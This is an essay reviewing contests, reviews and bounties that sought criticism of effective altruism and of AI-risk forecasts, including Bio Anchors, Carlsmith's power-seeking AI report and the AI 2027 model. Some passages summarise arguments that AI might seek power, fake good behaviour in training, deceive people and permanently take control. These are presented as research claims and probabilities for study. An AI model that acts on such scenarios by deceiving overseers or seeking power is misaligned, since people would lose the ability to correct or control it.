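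Kestin and Soares take the increase in participants' confidence as further evidence that participants really updated their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not the arguments were sound. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but the newcomers' estimates were higher afterwards. This should concern the organisers slightly if the experts' knowledge made their estimates more reliable.

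Written exchanges can be hard for outsiders to follow. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* summarises a discussion about the speed of progress between Narayanan and Cotra, an AI risk researcher. Its writer wanted to understand Narayanan's views and found the discussion surprisingly difficult to summarise. Readers may also respond more to news than to arguments. Interest in Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* surged in August 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Kapoor and Narayanan found this strange because their case for slow change didn't depend on AI's abilities levelling off.

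### Agreement on policy

Kapoor and Narayanan consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. The AI 2027 team, who offered bounties for criticism of their scenario, described the pair as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents" because both teams wanted measures such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

People with very different forecasts can support the same policy if it is cheap enough. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and Ben puts it at 0.1%, and both think a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a million units of money. A policy that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth 25,000 units to Ana and 100 to Ben. Both should support compulsory audits that achieved this for 50 units, but only Ana should support a long pause in AI development that achieved it for 5,000. Ben might still want audits that cost more than 100 units if they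 also reduced fraud or ordinary accidents.

In a paper for the research organisation RAND, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement at a more general level. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their future, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Yuan (2026), who introduced the paper to Chinese readers, highlights its claim that neither the United States nor China wants to lose the ability to decide its own future. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who never expects it could both accept these aims but use them to defend opposite policies. One might see a pause as the best way to keep control, while the other might think it gives governments too much power.

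The joint article is more specific, and its authors are open about their disagreements. But all its policy proposals are fairly undemanding, and it leaves out one of the teams' main disputes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan had urged policymakers to reject nonproliferation, or limiting who can develop or obtain powerful AI. The AI 2027 team had defended treaties between countries and restrictions on companies, and expected some trade-offs between the two approaches to be unavoidable. A politician who read only the article's eleven headings wouldn't learn of this dispute.

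Agreement on the less burdensome measures can still be useful. One reader thanked the two teams for making it harder to claim that a lack of agreement justifies abandoning caution. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that included internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Many other people had called for audits, so the joint article deserves little of the credit. The accord is also voluntary, whereas the two teams wanted the law to require AI developers to be open about safety.

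## The 2022 criticism and red-teaming contest

Effective altruists tried paying for criticism of their own movement in 2022, three years before the AI 2027 team offered bounties for faults in its scenario. The movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good, has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist foundation, probably had most of the money in the field. Criticism that changed effective altruists' minds about AI could therefore have redirected a lot of research.

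### Rules and prizes

Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Monrad ran the contest with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where Vaintrob worked. The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The organisers wanted to find errors in the movement's work, test its important ideas and raise the general standard of criticism. Vaintrob and colleagues told entrants that the best work would be critical, important, constructive, transparent, aware of existing replies, novel and focused, though entries didn't need all seven qualities. Winners would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000. The organisers were also prepared to pay $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". To reach people outside the movement, they offered 5% of the prize to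 anyone who referred a winning piece whose author hadn't entered it.

The organizers received 341 submissions by the deadline of 1 September 2022. They disqualified about 45, mostly for being written before the contest's March cutoff, and chose about 60 finalists. They gave $120,000 to 31 entries, and nobody won the $100,000 prize.

The judges cast nearly 800 votes. Every submission got at least two, which took up 682 votes and left fewer than 120 for a closer look at the best work. The results for many entries therefore depended on the opinions of two people, and the organisers warned that this was true even of some honourable mentions. Two judges gave more than a quarter of all the scores.

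### What won

The prizes went to a wide range of work:

| Subject | Entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and reasoning, including existential risk in general | 9 | $32,000 |
| The charity evaluator GiveWell | 4 | $27,000 |
| AI | 2 | $25,000 |
| Effective altruism as a movement and a way of life | 9 | $17,000 |
| Other organisations | 5 | $17,000 |
| Climate and energy | 2 | $2,000 |

Of the two entries on AI, Jennifer Lin's review of a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive won $20,000, and Haydn Belfield's essay on imagined arms races won $5,000.

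Belfield wrote about Leo Szilard, a physicist who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Both were intelligent and well-meaning, and both overestimated their opponent. Belfield feared that people working on AI would come to believe they were in a similar race against someone reckless and speed up the danger they wanted to prevent. The judges liked the history but found the advice vague, and weren't sure how much of it effective altruists already accepted.

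A few of the philosophical entries also bear on AI risk. In one, David Thorstad asked how much good it does to reduce existential risk if the risk stays high afterwards. If humanity has a one in five chance of dying out in every century, then after getting safely through this one it would survive only about four more on average. Someone who thinks that the risk is high and that reducing it is worth almost any effort therefore needs a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer. The judges awarded the entry $1,000, and gave another $1,000 to a reader whose comment supplied some of the reasons they thought Thorstad had neglected.

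### Lin's review of the AI forecast

Lin examined the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match people, using several biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. She estimated that the available computation would reach the required amount around 2050.

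*A review of the Bio Anchors report* (Lin, 2022) challenged two of Cotra's assumptions. The first was that the AI designs in use in 2022 could reach human-level ability if made large enough. Training may never find a network that can do a task, even if one exists. For example, a simple network trained only on small sums won't learn to add longer numbers, even though the rule is easy to state. The theorem that a big enough neural network can approximate almost any function, which some people take as a reason for optimism about such designs, therefore establishes only that a suitable network exists.

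One reader objected that this argument covered only the simplest kind of network, which has no memory. Lin agreed, and replied that the argument was meant to show that the theorem isn't evidence for Cotra's assumption and to illustrate how one might prove limits for other designs.

Lin's second argument was against treating the amount of computation evolution took to produce human intelligence as an upper limit on what a search would need to find it again. Researchers would first have to decide which designs to search through, and nobody knows how to choose a range wide enough to include whatever makes the brain work but narrow enough for the search to find it.

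A reader who disagreed thought the argument came down to intuition. He guessed that Lin gave this obstacle about a 50% chance of being real and Cotra about 10%, and he thought even 5% was generous. If he was right, a careful technical review had ended with much the same result as the 2023 forecasting study, in which people understood an argument but gave it very different weights.

The judges' main reservation was that Lin had shown which of Cotra's arguments were weak without helping anyone form a better view. People making decisions about AI need some estimate of when it will arrive, even if no estimate has solid support. Still, one judge reported being less convinced by the comparison with evolution after reading the review.

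There is no sign that Lin's criticism changed Cotra's forecast. She published a revised forecast, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), which gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) shows that she had made this revision by early August, about two months before the judges announced the prizes. Her timeline had shortened, the opposite of what Lin's doubts suggest, mainly because AI was progressing surprisingly fast and she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She doesn't seem to have published a reply to Lin.

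Later events suggest that the forecast's biggest error was instead its estimate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but she expected better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. With the other trends included, effective computation grew about 10.7 times a year, compared with the 3.6 times her figures implied. If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective computation of 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years at her rate and about 12 at the actual one.

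Cotra had admitted that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. An unpaid commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had come closer to the problem than the $20,000 review did, asking in effect why she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years when newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

Alexander also finds that AI has improved largely through more computation, with no change of paradigm so far, which counts somewhat against Lin's first argument. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was always estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. This objection is closer to Lin's concerns, because if we can't use biology to estimate how much computation AI needs, getting the trends right won't make the forecast reliable.

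### Sceptics about AI risk

Neither of the winning entries on AI argued that the danger is small. Lin's review was about AI timelines, and Belfield assumed the danger was real.

James Fodor's critique of AI takeover stories, including some by Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, was the closest to a sceptical entry that any judge mentioned publicly. It won nothing, but one judge listed it among their favourites and agreed that such stories often move too quickly and are too subjective. Even so, it may not count as sceptical, since a person can reject particular takeover stories and still think the overall risk is high.

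The contest may have received other sceptical essays. The EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page lists posts tagged for the contest, including *AGI Battle Royale*, about several AI systems fighting one another. But a tagged post wasn't necessarily an entry, since the list also includes the announcement of the FTX Future Fund. The organisers chose not to publish the list of finalists, and some entries were private, so outsiders can't tell how many sceptical essays lost or how good they were.

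From the beginning, people worried about who would take part. When the organisers asked for advice in March 2022, in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Lizka, finm and jtm), one reader asked how they would attract people from outside the movement. Another, John Halstead, suggested paying particular philosophers who weren't effective altruists to criticise the movement's main ideas, which would have been closer to a commissioned review. An open contest on the movement's own forum mostly reaches people who already read it.

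One of the judges noticed afterwards that effective altruism's loudest online critics hadn't entered, and guessed that they didn't want to improve a movement they hoped would disappear. People who think AI risk is a fantasy might feel the same way. Outsiders who did enter often lacked background knowledge. A judge who read 170 of the entries complained in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that almost all the academic papers criticized effective altruism as it had been years earlier, before it turned towards the long-term future.

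The biggest prize, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, a self-described relative outsider, for two posts about GiveWell. Bates had first asked on the forum which of the movement's models most deserved criticism, to avoid attacking a weak example. A sceptic about AI could have chosen a target the same way.

### What changed afterwards

The contest's clearest effect on a decision was outside AI. GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar, has supported deworming, the mass treatment of people for parasitic worms. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant rebuilt GiveWell's deworming calculation and argued that it should allow for the benefits to fade over time.

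This can matter a lot. A hypothetical treatment worth $100 a year for 40 years is worth $4,000 in total, but only about $1,740 if the benefit shrinks by 5% a year.

Alex Cohen, replying for GiveWell, agreed that allowing for more decay would make deworming look less cost-effective. If GiveWell had made the change earlier, it would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. He said GiveWell would do more research and that the critique would probably change some of its future recommendations. He also thought McGuire and colleagues might have overestimated the decay because of problems with how the benefits were measured.

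Their entry won $1,000. Bates's posts won $25,000, although the judges weren't sure GiveWell should change any recommendations because of them. Bates had rebuilt GiveWell's whole model and shown how to handle its uncertainty, which may well be more useful in the long run. Even so, the size of a prize was a poor guide to how much money the criticism could redirect.

GiveWell also announced a Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates, with a deadline of 31 October 2022. It accepted entries that people had submitted to the first contest. GiveWell announced its contest before the judges of the first one published their results, so the prizes can't have prompted it. Nobody seems to have said whether the first contest gave GiveWell the idea. GiveWell warned that it might not have time to answer every critique in full.

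Changes at the other organisations are harder to find. An anonymous critic won $5,000 for a history of CEA's projects that described too few staff, too few evaluations and poor communication. According to one judge, CEA accepted that this kind of scrutiny is good for the movement. But many of the problems dated from an earlier period, and no particular reform seems traceable to the essay.

Nuño Sempere won the same amount for arguing that Open Philanthropy's $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. Open Philanthropy had already ended the programme, so his criticism could at most have helped it notice a similar mistake sooner. There is no public evidence that this happened.

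Sempere also won $1,000 for a critique he had sent privately to the organisation concerned. The organisers encouraged him to report within a year on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if it had ignored his main points. They could sensibly have asked every winner for something similar. Because there was no general follow-up, most of the known effects are ones that somebody happened to mention in a comment.

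Some entries changed what individuals thought or did. Elizabeth Van Nostrand won $1,000 for arguing that effective altruists who encourage people to go vegan should warn them about nutrition. The judge who read 170 entries had been vegan for ten years, and came to think that the movement's advice had plausibly done some harm. Van Nostrand then organised blood tests with a grant from another funder. By her first update, two results had come back, only one of them from a vegan.

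That judge thought the contest had produced dozens of new points, but also that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. A point can keep coming back because effective altruists ignore it or because critics don't read one another. According to *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the organisers or their colleagues were planning a public list of unresolved criticisms to help tell these two causes apart.

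The judge also suggested why the effects might be hard to see. In this account, a fundamental criticism barely changes readers' minds at first, but it makes them slightly more likely to notice the problem when they next encounter it. After about three years, they have changed their minds and forgotten the essay. This is plausible, but it makes a contest that worked slowly look the same as one that didn't work. More than four years have passed since the first entries, so someone could now ask the judges what has stayed with them.

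### The conflict-of-interest essay and FTX

One of the losing entries became better known than most of the winners. Its writer, who used the name Sven Rone, argued that effective altruism had failed to recognise its own conflicts of interest, using Bankman-Fried as the main example. Members of a movement that depends on a few very rich donors have an incentive to hold opinions that suit those donors. Rone complained in particular that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably even though his donations gave it a conflict of interest.

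It won no prize, but a judge later named it, after some hesitation, as one of several near misses. The judge disagreed with parts of it but thought it described a real danger in relying on so few sources of funding.

When the organisers announced the results, a reader regretted that nobody seemed to have asked whether Bankman-Fried had made his money honestly, and mentioned the fees that cryptocurrency exchanges earn from scams. Another reader replied with a link to Rone's essay. FTX went bankrupt weeks later, in November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year.

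Rone had written about biased judgement, and the essay's summary does not claim that FTX was misusing its customers' money, so the judges did not clearly miss a warning. A $1,000 prize would hardly have uncovered the misuse. With 341 submissions on so many subjects, at least one losing entry was also likely to look prophetic within a year or two.

The judges can be blamed for the lesser failure of giving too little weight to the movement's dependence on a single donor. They were supposed to reward important criticism, and this dependence was important whether or not the donor was honest. If more people had taken Rone seriously, some organisations might have kept larger reserves or avoided promising money they hadn't yet received.

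Vaintrob and colleagues advised entrants not to criticise a specific individual's actions or question their motives, especially without asking that person first. This was reasonable, because an open contest with cash prizes could easily attract personal attacks, but such advice also discourages people from asking how a donor got rich. Complaints unsuitable for publication could go to CEA's community health team, though this didn't help critics who wanted the public to know.

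Bankman-Fried's own fund paid for the prizes. The organisers asked judges to step aside when an essay criticised their employer, but they couldn't do the same for essays that criticised Bankman-Fried, because he was paying for the whole contest. Nobody has produced evidence that this affected the scores. Still, giving Rone a prize with Bankman-Fried's money would have been awkward, and even an honest judge might have felt more comfortable rewarding another essay.

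No second contest followed. In *Prizes for EA Red Teaming*, a forum user who had found the contest useful writes that, as they understand it, it stopped because FTX had funded it. This is very likely at least part of the reason, since the fund collapsed along with the company, but the organisers don't appear to have confirmed it. The lack of a second contest is therefore weak evidence about whether they thought the first had worked.

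### Which criticism is easiest to welcome

In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (Mowshowitz, 2022), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the organisers had discouraged the most important criticism before anyone entered. He thought they wanted people to question effective altruism's tactics and, for the most part, its strategy, but not its underlying beliefs. He listed 21 of these beliefs, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what can be measured, and the idea that recruiting others to the movement is good. He disagreed with 13 of them outright and thought that effective altruists took another four too far.

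Mowshowitz drew most of his evidence from a close reading of the rules. For example, the organisers wrote that a critical piece could still conclude that the original work was broadly correct, and he took this as a hint that they would prefer that conclusion. He also objected to the request for constructive criticism, since a boss who only listens to problems that come with solutions will hear about fewer problems. He wanted the judges to ask only whether an entry had changed their minds about something important.

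The first of these rules has a more innocent history. When Lizka and colleagues proposed the contest in March, two readers pointed out that if only negative conclusions could win, writers would have a reason to be more negative than the evidence justified. Moorhouse agreed and promised to make the rule clearer. Mowshowitz recognised this danger too. But entrants hadn't necessarily read that discussion, and some may have read the rules the same way he did.

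He had said that the choice of winners would be "an informative experiment", and the results only partly support him. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. Under this approach, everyone must meet a minimum standard of decency but can decide for themselves what to do beyond it. That challenges several of the 21 beliefs. Most of the other large prizes went to critics who accepted the movement's goals.

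Mowshowitz's essay won $1,000. The judges complained that it was long and didn't recommend much that people could act on, so they marked it down partly by the standard it attacked. They acknowledged that they all had a conflict of interest in judging it, and at least one stepped aside.

His objections may have reached funders before the judges read them. According to *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022*, his first comments on the contest started a long public argument that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, joined and took seriously.

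Scott Alexander had nearly the opposite worry. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he explained that he had expected somebody to claim that organisations accept specific criticism to fend off deeper criticism, and had written his essay to argue the reverse, that they accept deeper criticism to fend off the specific kind. He compared Sempere's critique of the criminal justice grants with the complaint that effective altruists are too individualistic. He said he couldn't have guessed Sempere's conclusion in advance, that he could name people it would upset, and that it implied someone should do something differently. The broader complaint had none of these features, so everybody could applaud it without changing anything.

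Alexander thought broad criticism could be useful, but that it should grow out of specific failures. Astronomers had reason to doubt Newton's theory of gravity because it got Mercury's orbit wrong by about forty arc-seconds a century. A general feeling that the theory was inelegant would have been a much weaker reason. Similarly, a hundred essays like Sempere's might show that effective altruism had some deeper fault.

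The judges rewarded both kinds of critique, so the prizes don't settle this argument. The consequences slightly favour Alexander, since the only critique with a documented effect on grants was a narrow one about deworming. But the effects of narrow critiques are easier to trace. If a broad essay had slowly changed a funder's priorities, there might be no forum comment to show it.

Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 for his notes on effective altruism, described a third way to absorb criticism, which he called "EA judo". Suppose a critic says that effective altruists neglect political reform. Effective altruists reply that if political reform does more good, then effective altruism requires them to work on it. The reply treats the critic's objection to effective altruism as advice that strengthens the movement.

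This is sometimes a good answer. A critic who wants more work on political reform should be pleased if effective altruists start doing it. The reply evades the criticism when nobody changes what they do, or when the critic was really objecting to the aim of doing the most good. Giving Nielsen a prize for his essay was arguably an example of the technique, and several judges started using his phrase for it after reading the essay.

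Bob Jacobs later argued that it was misleading to describe the contest as being about criticism of effective altruism, given what it asked for and who won and lost. This seems too strong, since the judges rewarded a few people who rejected much of the movement's outlook, including Mowshowitz and Nielsen. His argument fits the AI entries better, because the winners there asked the community for better forecasts and fewer arms races but didn't dispute its basic worry.

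### Judges from inside the movement

At least six of the ten original judges listed a job or board position at an effective altruist organisation. Three had roles at CEA, and another was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. The organisers knew this was a problem. They asked judges to step aside where necessary, consulted outside experts on technical subjects and didn't allow anyone to veto an entry. They wanted controversial work to be able to win if some judges strongly supported it, because choosing only essays that no judge objected to would have favoured bland ones.

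These precautions work well against one hostile judge but badly against an assumption that nearly all the judges share. If everyone on a panel thinks that AI could easily kill us all, each judge may honestly find a sceptic's essay unconvincing, and the essay can lose without anyone vetoing it.

The main criterion made this more likely. An essay was supposed to do well if it changed a judge's mind, but confident judges, like the sceptics in the 2023 study, can't expect to change their minds often. A judge who is 95% sure of a claim can expect at most about a 10% chance that an essay will bring them down to 50%. For a judge who is 60% sure, the chance can be as high as 80%. The contest therefore gave critics better odds on questions the judges hadn't made up their minds about, although a movement that wants to find its mistakes needs to test the beliefs it is sure of at least as much.

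The judges could also reward an essay that persuaded them of something false, since they couldn't wait to find out whether it was right. In Lin's case, more than three years passed before anyone had a reasonable idea of what was wrong with the forecast.

Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, perhaps united by some other ideology, and thought it might well reach different conclusions. One of the judges said this might attract the kinds of criticism the contest had lacked. Opponents would have their own blind spots and might reward essays simply for being hostile. But if both panels had read the same 341 entries, the organisers could have compared their choices and looked for good criticism that only the opponents had recognised.

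## Commissioned reviews and prizes for critiques of AI risk arguments

The 2022 contest invited criticism of almost anything effective altruists did, and only two of its 31 prizes went to entries about AI. Other schemes have sought criticism of specific claims about AI risk. In one, the funder announced in advance how far its probabilities would have to move for it to pay.

### Reviews of Carlsmith's report

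In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on the danger that AI systems will seek power and permanently take it from humanity by 2070. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) splits this danger into six steps. The first three are that people become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically in the real world, that they have strong incentives to build it, and that it is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive. The last three are that some of these systems do enormous damage by seeking power, that humanity permanently loses control as a result, and that this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

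Carlsmith gave the last three steps probabilities of 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. His total for all six was about 5%, which implies about 20% for the first three together:

20% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, with some replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The reviewers included an anonymous academic computer scientist and several philosophers, among them David Thorstad, who later won a prize in the 2022 contest. At least four of the twelve worked on AI risk or soon would: Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

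In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was "much too low". He and Lifland objected to how Carlsmith had divided up the problem. Like Teshi in the 2023 study, they thought it might be more natural to ask what must go right for humanity to reach safety.

When an argument has many steps, slightly underestimating the probability of each one can also make the total much too low. Someone who gives each of six steps 80% ends up at 26%, but if the right number for each was 95%, the total should have been 74%. Carlsmith knew about this problem and included a version of his argument with fewer steps in an appendix. A reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining the danger so narrowly that it excludes other risks from AI also produces a low number.

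Later, Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasting by superforecasters, asked some of them to review the report as well. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published their answers that October:

| Step, if the earlier steps happen | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI does enormous damage by seeking power | 65% | 25% |
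| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps happen by 2070 | 5% | 1% |

They disagreed most with Carlsmith about whether AI that had already done enormous damage would go on to take control permanently. He thought this was eight times as likely as they did.

The superforecasters' figures are inconsistent. The three steps in the table multiply to 0.5%, so the chance of all six happening can't be 1%, even if the first three are certain. The inconsistency probably arises because these are group figures, and the typical answer to each question can come from a different person. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if it arrived by then. Together these imply about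 a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. The later deadline could explain the difference, but people may also give lower answers when someone breaks a question into steps.

Carlsmith changed his estimate, but it is unclear whether the reviews were the reason. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, closer to Soares's estimate, but gave no reason in his note about the change. After the superforecasters' reviews, he moved somewhat in their direction.

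### The Future Fund's AI worldview prize

In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered far more money to anyone who could change its mind about AI than it was paying for the criticism contest. Nick Beckstead of the fund explained that hundreds of millions of dollars depended on judgements that too few outsiders had examined. He thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", and equally possible that the fund should care about AI even more.

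He therefore published his probabilities, along with what the fund would pay anyone whose work moved them far enough:

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, humanity loses control of it and dies out or loses much of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| People develop AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
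| People develop AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund defined AGI roughly as a world in which a computer program can do any job a person can do, for $25 an hour or less. An essay that didn't reach a threshold could still win $200,000 if the fund considered it the new standard work on a question or the standard critique of the fund's position. The fund also guaranteed at least six prizes of $15,000 or more.

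Beckstead recognised that people might not trust someone who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit that it had been a mistake. He planned to have a panel of superforecasters read some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant would get at least $200,000.

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the prize might fail. Several said they didn't know his cruxes. He had already read most of the arguments they would make, so they couldn't tell which missing belief explained the disagreement. Others thought three months was too short to develop a new argument, or complained that the fund didn't promise to read every entry. One reader said that about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum before the judges chose them.

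The scope was narrow too. Someone might accept Beckstead's probabilities and still argue that nobody could do much to reduce the risk, or that another danger deserved the money more. Either argument could have changed how the fund spent its money without changing any of the three numbers.

One reader doubted that outside experts would bother to enter, given how funders had treated earlier critics. Open Philanthropy had obtained reviews of a report that took seriously the possibility that the world economy would grow by 30% a year before 2100. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at "Like 0% low", and another economist, Ben Jones, thought such growth very unlikely. Yet Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that, after examining the subject from many angles, he believed more strongly that this could be the most important century.

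The report's author replied that the reviews were more positive than these extracts suggested. He also thought they were useful, because Open Philanthropy could stop worrying that it had completely missed something and would know why some experts disagreed. That is a benefit, but an economist who hoped to change the funder's mind could reasonably have found the record discouraging.

The fund never got to test its prize amounts, because FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

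### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own contest, with less money and different judges and rules, so that the work people had already put into their entries would not go to waste (Open Philanthropy, 2022). One reader, who worried that effective altruism was becoming an echo chamber, welcomed the contest as a chance to find out whether it was.

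The rules, in Open Philanthropy (2023), asked for essays on one of two questions:

- What is the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees whose answers already ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs. The contest set no thresholds. Two-thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest were for clarifying the underlying concepts.

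Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000:

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape control |
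| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour in training by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases can give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe from causing an existential catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty at each step changes the estimated risk |

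Halperin, Mazlish and Chow treated interest rates as a forecast of AGI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. If investors expected either outcome within 30 years, they would want to save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. Rates were too low for this, so they concluded that either AGI wasn't coming soon or many investors were wrong. Daniel Eth objected that investors obviously weren't expecting AGI, since hardly anyone outside a few small communities took it seriously. Matthew Barnett wasn't sure that rates would rise, because people who hoped for longer lives or feared missing out on enormous wealth might invest more. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, thought the essay still provided some evidence, because investors have a strong incentive to be right.

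Pope's essay disputed an argument for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. Supporters point to humans, whose abilities grew explosively after a long period of slow evolution. Pope argued that the cause of this growth doesn't apply to AI. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, so abilities shot up once humans could pass large amounts of knowledge to their children. Developers don't throw away what an AI has learned in this way, so there is no similar bottleneck to remove. A reader, Max H, objected that the sharp left turn concerns AI at or above human level, and that current training methods had produced nothing close to it. Pope answered that his essay also covered two ways AI of about that level might suddenly improve, and argued that people could manage both.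 Max H replied that the improvement needn't be sudden, because even a small and fairly gradual one might leave an AI clever enough to think about its own training and deceive people.

Alex Bates, who had won the most money in the 2022 contest, multiplied a chain of probabilities much as Carlsmith had, but combined the answers of many people. Jaime Sevilla thought the main mistake was to treat each person's answers to the different steps as unrelated. If one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each, their overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Pairing every answer to the first step with every answer to the second lowers the average to 25%, even though neither forecaster's answers have changed.

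Several of the prizewinning arguments had serious critics, and the judges did not claim to accept them all. Schukraft said that the judges had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, he said he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a particular judge's probabilities or identified a crux, but nobody seems to have answered publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that without this information, people couldn't tell which points were worth pursuing.

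The contest showed that judges from inside the movement could reward sceptics, which the 2022 contest had left in doubt. Schukraft said the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. This did not surprise him, because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their views. The 2022 judges had looked for useful criticism of any kind and had far fewer essays on AI to choose from.

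Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its view of AI was the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament, which was not a contest entry, and awarded the institute a separate $75,000 for it. In December 2022, it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research, 28 times what it later paid the contest's winners. There is no public sign that the contest changed any grant.

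### Bounties for mistakes in AI 2027

The AI 2027 authors, who later wrote a joint article with two of their opponents, offered much smaller sums in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind about a forecast important enough that they would have written the scenario differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

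Two critics concentrated on the model behind the date in the title. The model predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version took the length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, and assumed that it would keep doubling. In about half of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

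A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked out what this assumption implied. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. The whole endless series adds up to

4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months,

so the predicted length of task becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Peter Johnson, the other critic, changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That is 60 billion times shorter, but the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. Johnson joked that a sloth with an abacus would also get there within a few years.

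The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part of the model quickly, but argued that nobody should apply it to a sloth, because progress wouldn't have been speeding up at that point. The project also had a second model that depended less on this assumption.

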